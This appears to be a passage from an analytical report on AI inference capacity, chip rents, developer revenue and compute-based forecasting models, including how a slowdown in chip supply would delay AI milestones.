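Longer reasoning also reduces how many people a provider can serve. If each answer takes 14 times as many tokens, the same chips can answer only about a fourteenth as many questions. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference mainly for customers or inside their training programmes. Of these two uses, only inference for customers grows with the number of answers served.

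### Token demand and inference capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the world's inference capacity with the demand for tokens. For capacity, it assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing capacity, did nothing but run Kimi K2.6. The result depends heavily on the length of the requests:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
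|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (typical of coding agents) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (long agent sessions) | 500 million |

This capacity grows about 3.4x a year, as companies install more chips and newer chips are more powerful. Memory bandwidth grows faster, at 4.1x a year, so arithmetic will eventually become the limiting factor.

On the demand side, Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. The research group Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion per second. Both figures were growing about 10x a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity.

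The levels of use and capacity are harder to compare than their growth rates, because the usage figures appear to include input tokens and the capacity figures do not. With eight input tokens for each output token, 5 billion tokens per second includes about 560 million output tokens, or 3% of the 20 billion the chips could produce. At the growth rates above, demand would take more than three years to catch up with capacity.

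More realistic assumptions bring that date closer. If half of the chips serve customers and the average model takes five times as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, demand catches up in about 14 months. Including the other 60% of the world's computing capacity would extend this to about two years.

Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens software engineers might use. Meta's employees averaged about a million a day each, and Apple reportedly allowed some of its engineers to spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could supply the higher figure if each request had 25,000 input tokens, but only an eighth of it if each had 128,000.

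The warning of a crunch therefore depends more on continued growth and longer requests than on current token use. The higher estimate for engineers is a spending limit, which few may reach. Epoch AI also acknowledges it does not know which models produce the tokens it counts. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for compute is growing much less than 10x a year.

Real requests from agents also differ from the single questions and answers in this calculation. SemiAnalysis, which runs the benchmark that Epoch AI used, describes long exchanges that reuse much of the text already processed, with bursts of requests from sub-agents. The reuse saves computation, but the bursts make it harder to use capacity fully. The 4.6x growth in Li's index of agentic capacity is faster than 3.4x but less than half the growth in tokens.

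### Shortages in 2026

Some providers ran short of computing power much earlier than would be expected from these calculations. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic began limiting access at busy times in March 2026, and in April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other uses. GitHub, the code-hosting site, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its programming assistant.

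Restrictions like these are fairly weak evidence of a worldwide shortage. A subscription with a fixed monthly price encourages heavy use, and a provider can run out of capacity while chips elsewhere are idle. Anthropic said in its filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, but the shortage for customers was partly the result of its choice to use most of that compute for R&D.

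Rental prices are better evidence because they show what buyers will pay for more capacity. The rent for an H100 rose about 30% from November 2025 to April 2026, even though a chip launched in 2022 would normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. In July, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel reported that spot prices, which buyers pay when they rent without a long contract, were more than 40% above their February low.

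Large buyers may pay even more, because they need security and many chips in one place. Patel cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price.

### Falling token prices and rising rents

Token prices can fall while chip rents rise, as the following formula shows:

token price = rent per chip-hour ÷ (tokens per chip-hour × (1 − margin))

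The margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving the model. Suppose a chip rents for $2.00 an hour and produces 1,000 output tokens per second, and the provider's margin is 50%. The provider then charges $1.11 per million tokens. A year later the rent is $2.80, but better software and smaller models have raised output to 3,000 tokens per second. At the same margin, the price falls to $0.52 per million tokens.

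The lower price can push rents up. If customers buy five times as many tokens in response, the provider needs 1.7 times as many chips despite the better software. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. If customers buy only twice as many tokens, the provider needs fewer chips, and rents probably fall.

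A falling token price is therefore mainly evidence of greater efficiency or stronger competition, and only weak evidence about whether chips are scarce. A rising chip rental price shows that demand for chips is growing faster than supply at the old price, but not whether that demand comes from customers or from developers' own research.

### Revenue per unit of compute

Revenue comes closer to measuring usefulness. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his count, the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026.

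Dwarkesh Patel's July 2026 argument starts from Anthropic, whose revenue had grown 10x in a year while developers' compute typically grew 3x. His reasoning can be written as

revenue = compute × price of compute × serving share ÷ (1 − margin)

If revenue grows 10x and compute grows 3x, the other terms together must contribute a factor of 3.3. Either compute becomes more expensive, a larger share of it serves customers, or margins rise.

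Patel thought all three were happening, but that two could not continue for long. Developers want to keep compute for training better models, and margins, already around 80%, would have to reach about 94% to provide the whole factor of 3.3. He concluded that if revenue kept growing 10x a year, compute would have to become much more expensive. He calculated that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price.

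Anthropic's filing, published three months later, allows a partial test. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose 14x and spending on compute rose 3.8x, a gap of 3.7x. These figures are in dollars, so they already include any rise in the price of compute. The serving share fell from 44% to 27%, which made the gap larger. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84, so higher margins explain more than the whole gap.

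A higher margin at Anthropic could come from using its market position to charge more, or from getting more tokens from each chip. If a provider doubles the tokens it gets from each chip and keeps its prices the same, its margin also rises. Anthropic's accounts do not separate the two causes.

Timing also affects the ratio. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and Epoch AI puts compute spending at nearly $10 billion, so the ratio fell to about $1.70. The filing had warned that new capacity could arrive before the revenue it was meant to support. That is a better explanation for the drop than a decline in Claude's usefulness, which is unlikely over three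 months.

OpenAI does not show the same pattern. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Its compute spending also grows about 3x a year, so its revenue per dollar of compute has hardly changed. Patel's puzzle may therefore be specific to Anthropic, which was gaining customers unusually fast.

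Some of Patel's readers objected that Chinese open-weight models offer similar services at a fraction of the cost. This is a stronger argument against high margins than against high rents, because open models need chips too. Patel acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have often been wrong, but he thinks chip supply responds to demand more slowly than the supply of most commodities. He attributes 1.8x of the annual 3x growth in compute to AI taking factory capacity from other devices, and expects this source of growth to start running out by the end of 2027. Without it, compute would grow only about 1.7x a year.

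### What else limits adoption

Inference capacity limits how much AI can be used, though actual use will be lower if customers want less than providers can serve at the going price. In February 2026, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, said that compute would be "the rate limit" on AI's effect on the economy, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). He guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even at 1% a day, the gap would grow 38-fold in a year, so growth at that rate can only be a short surge.

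For many tasks, other limits matter more. Models are still unreliable at some work that companies would pay for. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Customers also take time to change how they work. In the mid-2025 survey that Epoch AI used for its demand estimate, only 47% of software developers used AI every day, even though programming is one of its most successful uses. And some work depends on events outside a computer. One of Patel's readers gave the example of drug development, where AI can speed up design but a new drug still needs human trials.

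Computing capacity may also outgrow the work available for it. Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough for them to do. Forecasters who assume all of that capacity will be used could greatly overestimate adoption.

Chip rents help show which limit applies. While rents are rising, extra chips will probably lead to more use by customers or in research. If rents fall faster than new chips make old ones obsolete, capacity is probably growing faster than demand, and more chips will do little to speed up adoption.

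## How do forecasting models link markets to AI outcomes?

Published forecasting models first convert spending and chip supply into effective compute, then convert effective compute into an AI outcome, such as the year when AI could do all the coding at an AI company. The models are fairly similar in the first step and very different in the second.

### Why forecasters use an intermediate variable

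A forecaster could leave out effective compute and extrapolate AI companies' revenue directly. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, does this as a rough check. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1x a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the world's annual economic output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this result some weight but does not rely on it, because revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to a given level of capability.

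Spending and chip output are easy to observe, and companies announce their plans in advance, but it is much harder to see how either affects capability. There have been only a few generations of leading models, and chips, prices and training methods changed with each one. A line fitted to spending and test scores would combine the effects of all these changes.

Effective compute lets forecasters split the problem into parts that different people can estimate. Chip analysts can study physical compute, machine-learning researchers algorithmic efficiency, and others how capability rises with effective compute. A forecaster can then revise one part without redoing the rest. Davidson's 2023 model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the new data his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according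 to the AI Futures Project.

### The condition behind the method

The method works only if markets affect capability solely through effective compute. Two developers with the same effective compute should then have equally capable models, however they spent their money. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, relies on this condition when it uses effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for capability.

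A developer with more money can hire better researchers, who find better methods and so raise algorithmic efficiency, A. This benefit still passes through effective compute, but a model in which A follows a fixed trend omits it.

Data purchases are harder to represent. A general improvement in data counts as a higher A, but a developer that pays doctors to write training examples may get a model that is much better at medicine and hardly better at programming, in which case no single value of A describes the model.

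Markets also affect AI outcomes through user feedback. A developer can learn from its customers' corrections and the answers they accept, so two developers with the same chips and methods may get different results if one has more customers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that learning from all the AI agents in use might even make up for current models' need for large amounts of data.

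Forecasters can meet the condition by counting every such gain as part of A, but A would then depend on spending, hiring and customers, and nobody could measure it before testing the finished model. The problem is small while developers' spending on staff, data and chips grows at about the same rate, because the past relation between effective compute and capability already reflects all three. It becomes serious when the proportions change, for example if a chip shortage leads developers to spend more on data.

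### Multiplying three growth rates

The simplest current model, from Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI*, multiplies the growth rates of computation per dollar, investment and algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute growth of about 10x a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in three years and ten billion-fold in ten. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed workload by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, work that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

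The calculation has no capability requirement, so it cannot predict when any particular kind of AI will arrive. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will grow steadily, exponentially or somewhere in between.

The calculation uses 3x a year for algorithms, but the paper also cites an estimate of 6x. At 6x, effective compute grows 22.5x a year and after three years is eight times as large as it would be at 3x. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and advise readers to look up current estimates of each factor. They consider 10x a year conservative because it is at the low end of published estimates.

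### Cotra's and Davidson's models

Cotra's 2020 model added an estimate of how much compute it would take to train a human-level system, based on comparisons with the human brain. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that this date depends on computation per dollar, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress, each of which grows exponentially in the model and then levels off. Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years and that spending on AI training might eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her median estimate of the compute required was about 10³⁵ FLOP, and her forecast date was about 2050, later revised to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten.

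Davidson kept Cotra's requirement and added feedback. In his model, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest. Investors also start spending much more once they realise how important AI is, a "wakeup" that he guessed would come around 2034. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record. It cites Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and Shane Legg, who since 2001 has given even odds of it happening by 2028. This is weak evidence so far, since neither date has arrived. Hans Moravec's first prediction, made in 1988, was for 2010.

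### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI published the Direct Approach model in 2023. It estimates when a developer could train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution if people used it widely. The model counts transformative AI as achieved once

investment × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency > compute requirement

Investment in the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows 2.5x to 3.5x a year (80% interval). Growth slows as investment approaches a ceiling of 0.014% to 1.5% of world output, which was about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023.

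Epoch AI calculates computation per dollar by multiplying a chip's speed by its useful life and dividing by its price. The starting value is 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Owners replace chips after about three years if new chips get 30% faster each year, but keep them for 12 years if progress stops. At the starting rate, $61 million bought about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, within the range estimated for GPT-4.

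Algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the rate estimated for image recognition. Epoch AI adjusts this rate because transformative AI may progress faster or slower, and caps the total gain.

The requirement comes from the scaling law for loss. The reducible part of a language model's loss measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. As this loss falls, the judge needs to read more text before deciding. Epoch AI guesses that a transformative system could write 2,000 to 222,000 tokens of expert-level scientific text (80% interval) before a human judge could reliably tell that a machine wrote it. Its median guess is that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge.

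A rough calculation converts these guesses into FLOP. The middle of the range is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge, or 400 for an ideal one. For an ideal judge to need 400 tokens to go from even odds to 90% certainty, the removable loss must fall to about 0.0055 per token. With the constants in Epoch AI's scaling law, the combination of parameters and data that reaches this loss with the least compute takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.

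Epoch AI treats this kind of result as an upper bound, because there may be more efficient ways to automate reasoning than imitating human text. It therefore reduces the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths, which lowers a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

If investment grows 3x a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.5x and computation per dollar 1.3x, effective compute grows about 10x a year and reaches the requirement in about six years, or 2029. Epoch AI's full simulation has the same median year, although the rough calculation leaves out the ceilings and the gains that Epoch AI expects from more specialised chips. The simulation gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises slowly after 2030 because, in many simulated futures, investment and algorithmic efficiency approach their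 ceilings before effective compute reaches the requirement.

The main weakness is that the requirement depends on guesses about human judges. Because loss falls slowly with scale, making the text ten times as long raises the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 4.6 after Epoch AI's adjustment. The adjusted increase equals nearly five years of growth at 10x a year. Writing that resembles a scientific paper may also contain no useful discovery.

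Epoch AI describes its guesses as "illustrative and highly speculative" and says the forecast does not represent its researchers' overall views. The adjustment for the upper bound partly addresses the criticism, but the factor of two sevenths is also a judgement.

The trends also depend on which data the forecaster chooses. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for investment growth from 1.3–1.9x a year to 2.5–3.5x when it switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs. Using the middle of each range, this change makes projected investment after six years more than 30 times as high, before any spending ceiling is applied.

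### The GATE model

In the Direct Approach model, investment follows a set path regardless of what AI earns. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) instead treats investment as a choice that depends on what AI adds to the economy. It simulates a loop from investment to compute, automation and output, then back to investment.

Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, such as buildings and machines. A dollar spent on chips initially buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Chips cost more when compute expands rapidly, because suppliers cannot keep up. With illustrative values for the cost formula (an exponent of 3 and an adjustment period of one year), adding as much compute in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and adding twice as much, as the world did in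 2025, costs 4.3 times the normal price.

The stock of effective compute then changes as follows:

change in effective compute = software gains on existing chips + new chips × software efficiency − losses from ageing chips

Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. Ageing removes about 30% of installed capacity each year. Research spending improves both hardware and software, but each improvement makes the next one harder to achieve.

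The planner splits effective compute between training and inference. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" can do them. Extra inference can also partly make up for a smaller training run.

The share of tasks AI does depends on how much effective compute full automation requires and how far below that level further automation begins. Suppose full automation takes 10³⁴ FLOP, further automation begins four orders of magnitude lower, and AI already does 10% of tasks. The share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP, then rises to 55% at 10³² and 100% at 10³⁴.

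Automating some tasks has a limited effect on output because the economy still needs the others. With *GATE*'s default setting, unlimited AI labour for a third of all tasks multiplies the total labour input by 1.9 if displaced workers stay idle, and by 2.8 if they all move to the remaining tasks, as the model assumes by default.

Higher output lets the planner buy more chips and fund more research, and the loop starts again. The planner can also invest before the revenue arrives because it expects future benefits. With median parameters, the model predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

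A common objection to models of this kind is that no such planner exists. Companies decide how much to invest in AI, and they do not receive all the benefits of their research. The planner in *GATE* counts all of those benefits and knows how automation will proceed, so the model may greatly overstate investment. The paper acknowledges this and offers two optional settings, one that makes the planner underestimate the returns to research and one that makes it uncertain how much compute automation will need.

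These settings correct the amount of investment, but *GATE* still does not model markets. It has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show whether AI companies could borrow enough to pay for the chips.

The paper also acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish a method that does an old task with less compute from one that makes a new task possible. According to the paper, nobody yet understands how the two are related well enough to model them separately. The paper also leaves out data, which could make its forecasts of automation too early, and any effect of AI on research outside computing, which could make its forecasts of economic growth too low.

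### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence about the compute requirement than comparisons with the human brain. Its model first predicts an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace all the coders at a leading AI company. The forecasters guess what METR time horizon such a system would need, then extrapolate METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute reaching it would take.

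The model starts with forecasts of a leading company's compute and staff. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding, so the company can run more experiments:

research effort = number of useful experiments × research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort raises software efficiency, but improvements get harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, which determines how much coding and research AI can do next.

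After the Automated Coder, the model predicts when AI will match the best human researcher's taste and replace all human researchers. It then estimates how fast AI could improve itself. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. But with median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so continued acceleration would need more compute or better coding.

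The model's median date for full coding automation is late 2030 with parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, to allow for errors in the model and possible data shortages, which the model assumes will not slow progress.

The group's earlier model, used for *AI 2027*, predicted a "superhuman coder" (a stricter milestone) in January 2027, while the new one predicts it in December 2031. About two years of the delay come from the new model's smaller estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute in experiments, and other new parameter values each add about a year. Most of the change came from improving the model rather than new evidence about AI. In January 2026, the group corrected an error in the comparison, which made the new forecast slightly later.

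In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticised this model, which has 33 parameters. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter's value.

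The AI Futures Project largely concedes the point. Kokotajlo says he is nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, though he considers it the best single source of evidence. With his parameters, switching from an accelerating trend to a steady one delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, the forecast becomes 2030. He would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, but nobody has measured this regularly enough.

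### Kwa's simpler version

Kwa's alternative at METR has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Software efficiency starts by growing 5x a year, and physical compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. AI does 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and this share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so the work speeds up by

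1 / (1 − share automated)

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed of the work, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Total research speeds up less, because it also depends on compute and has diminishing returns to extra labour. The model's median year for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between his simpler model and the original is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took his parameter values partly from other forecasting models and partly from asking people in the field. He also could not test his model on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

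Kwa and Lifland disagree about how well labour and compute can replace each other in research. Kwa uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, while the AI Futures Model uses a median of about 0.87. Lifland reportedly objects that with σ at 1, infinite compute would produce infinite progress even if labour stayed constant. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little during the forecast for this to matter much. If the two inputs have equal weight, ten times the labour raises research effort 3.2x with σ at 1 and 2.9x with σ at 0.87, a small difference that supports Kwa. With 100 times the labour, the increases are 10x and 6.8x.

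### Where the models differ

The table compares the models on the points that matter most for a forecast based on market data.

| Model | What it compares effective compute with | Algorithmic progress | Does AI income affect investment? | Input that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Nothing | Fixed at 3x a year | No | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Direct Approach | Compute needed to write like a human expert | Fixed trend with a limit | No | Length of text a human judge needs |
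| *GATE* | Compute needed to automate every task | Depends on research spending | Yes, through world output | Compute for full automation, and the gap before it |
| AI Futures Model | Compute needed for a time horizon that matches a coding staff | Depends on labour, experiments and research taste | No | Shape of the time-horizon trend |
| Kwa's model | Compute needed to automate half of AI research | Depends on labour and compute | No | Speed of automation, and how fast research gets harder |

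The models forecast different events: transformative AI in 2029, human-level AI in 2034 and full coding automation in late 2030. Averaging these dates would therefore be meaningless. A company could, for example, automate its coding years before AI can do every task in the economy.

How a model treats algorithmic progress affects what happens in it during a chip shortage. If algorithmic progress follows a fixed trend in the model, a shortage reduces only physical compute. In the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model, a shortage also leaves researchers with less compute for experiments, so algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly. In *GATE*, software research depends on spending alone, with no separate input for experiments. *GATE* could therefore underestimate how much a shortage slows research, even though it is the most detailed of these models on the economics of chip supply.

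Only *GATE* links investment to what AI adds to the economy. In the others, spending would stay on its assumed path even if AI earned much less than investors expected. This is a serious omission now that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is close to their operating cash flow. Forecasters using the other models have to change the spending path by hand when investors lose confidence.

In all the models that give a date, the relation between effective compute and capability is among the largest sources of uncertainty. In the Direct Approach model, investment over six years varies by a factor of about eight across the 80% range for investment growth, while the compute requirement varies by more than nine orders of magnitude across the 80% range for the length of text. For METR's simpler model, Kwa names two key uncertainties that better data on chip sales would not resolve, namely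 how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks.

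## How much does a change in chip supply change the forecast?

If training compute grew half as fast, effective compute would probably grow 28% to 50% more slowly, measured in orders of magnitude per year. The size of the slowdown depends mainly on whether algorithms can keep improving at their old rate with fewer chips.

### Halving the growth of training compute

Suppose a developer's training compute grows 4x a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. A shortage then cuts the growth of training compute to 2x a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. The table shows two possible results, the first if efficiency still grows 3x a year and the second if its growth also halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.73x.

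| | Before the shortage | Efficiency unaffected | Efficiency slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per year | 4x | 2x | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 3x | 3x | 1.73x |
| Effective compute, per year | 12x | 6x | 3.5x |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Share of the old pace | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| Time to reach 1,000x effective compute | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |

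Pass-through is the share of a change in hardware supply that appears as a change in effective compute or capability. Growth in training compute fell by 50% in both cases, while growth in effective compute fell by 28% in one and 50% in the other, so pass-through is 56% and 100% respectively. Where pass-through falls between these two figures depends largely on whether researchers can replace experiments with labour, which is still debated.

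Pass-through also depends on how fast efficiency was growing before the shortage. If it was growing 10x a year and the shortage did not affect it, growth in effective compute would slow only from 40x to 20x a year, which is 81% of the old pace on a log scale.

The delay is longer for more distant milestones. At half the old pace, a milestone one year away slips by one year, and a milestone five years away slips by five.

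### Moving chips to training

A developer short of chips can keep its training compute growing for a while by taking chips from other uses. Suppose final training runs use 10% of its research compute and experiments use 90%, which is one estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and suppose total research compute now grows only 2x a year. To keep training compute growing 4x a year, the developer has to double the share for training every year, to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. In the fourth year it would need 160%, so growth in training compute has to slow down.

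Reallocation has delayed the slowdown by three years. Training compute is then 8x what it would have been with a constant share. The ratio stays at 8x because, from then on, training compute grows only as fast as total compute.

The delay also slows the growth of the developer's experiment compute. Experiments now get 20% of a total that is eight times as large, so their compute has risen only 1.8x in three years instead of 8x. If research needs experiments, the shortage now slows gains in algorithmic efficiency instead of growth in physical compute. Taking chips from customers instead would protect research but reduce revenue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for only one or two more years by reallocating chips.

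The same limit applies to reallocation between companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. To continue at 4x after that, they would need the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

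### Fewer new chips, more chips in total

Developers train and run models on the stock of chips already installed, and chip sales add to that stock. If sales fall, the stock still grows as long as owners install more computing power than they retire.

This example uses the earlier estimates of the world's chip stock and counts the stock at the end of 2024 as one unit. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, the stock reaches 8 units by the end of that year, including 5 added during the year. The table shows the effect of different sales levels in 2027, ignoring the small share of chips that owners retire.

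| New computing power in 2027 | Units added | Stock at year end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay on trend | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6x |
| Spending stays flat, chips give 1.49x more per dollar | 7.5 | 15.5 | 1.9x |
| Additions stay flat | 5 | 13 | 1.6x |
| Additions fall by half | 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.3x |

Growth can slow severely even while the chip stock is still increasing. If additions halve, the stock grows 1.3x, compared with 2.7x in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, that is little more than a quarter of the 2026 pace.

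How much this matters depends on whether progress follows the growth of compute or its amount. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI development after systems have automated machine-learning engineering, it follows the amount:

pace of progress = research productivity × (compute used for capability research)^0.5

In the model, the pace of AI progress scales with research compute to the power of 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. If compute stopped growing, progress would still speed up, because productivity is assumed to rise tenfold on the way to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If compute grew 2x a year instead of 4x, progress would be 29% slower after one year and 50% slower after two. The exponent is an assumption, and AI systems have not yet reached the stage where the model begins.

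### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic result in November 2025, when they studied how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. Their two main assumptions were that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how hard new improvements have become to find. The second assumption leaves out research labour, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips.

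The derivation has three steps, with all growth rates logarithmic. By the first assumption,

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second step links efficiency to experiments. Because improvements get harder to find, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of experiment compute, where r is the returns parameter. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of the adjustment to this rate takes only months.

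Finally, they assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research and development (R&D) compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, which gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, so γ × (1 + r) must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, which is the 100% pass-through in the first table.

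The paper's estimates are 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for r, so compute growth of 4x a year would lengthen the horizon 3.4x a year. That is close to the old trend of doubling every seven months. But we can't conclude that compute growth caused the horizon to lengthen just because both grew steadily, since staff and spending also grew over the same years.

Adding human labour changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This check does not count AI assistants as labour.

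For a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended it with the company's own spending projections to 2030, as the news site The Information had reported them, and assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and then slows. The delays are large:

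| Length of task | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown starts. If γ also falls as training runs grow, which the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen results suggests, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

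### What the 2026 data say

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, or grown 8x a year. If they were strictly proportional to compute, growth in R&D compute would have had to rise from 4x to about 11x a year. OpenAI's computing power grew only about 4x a year through 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending has recently grown 3x a year.

Anthropic fits the theory better. Its spending on R&D compute rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which could have bought about seven times as many operations if chips improved as usual. That would explain more than half of the acceleration. Reasoning models and AI assistance, which the model doesn't represent directly, could account for the rest. The 2026 data weaken the claim of strict proportionality, but they do not show that progress could continue at this pace without more compute.

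Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. The ECI score of Claude Fable 5 implied a time horizon of about 21 hours in June 2026. Three more doublings would bring it to about 170 hours, or one working month. That would take until mid-2027 at the recent pace and until early 2028 at the old one. Either way, AI would reach the 50% milestone around or before the projected slowdown, and most of the four-year delay would disappear. But the 21-hour figure is an extrapolation, and agents do much worse than this on OpenAI's real research tasks.

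Forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts from mid-January looked much too conservative a month later.

The expected date of the slowdown has changed less. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI still planned to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027, according to Epoch AI. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* found that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing about 3.55x a year, and also forecast that this growth would slow after 2028.

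### A fall in AI investment

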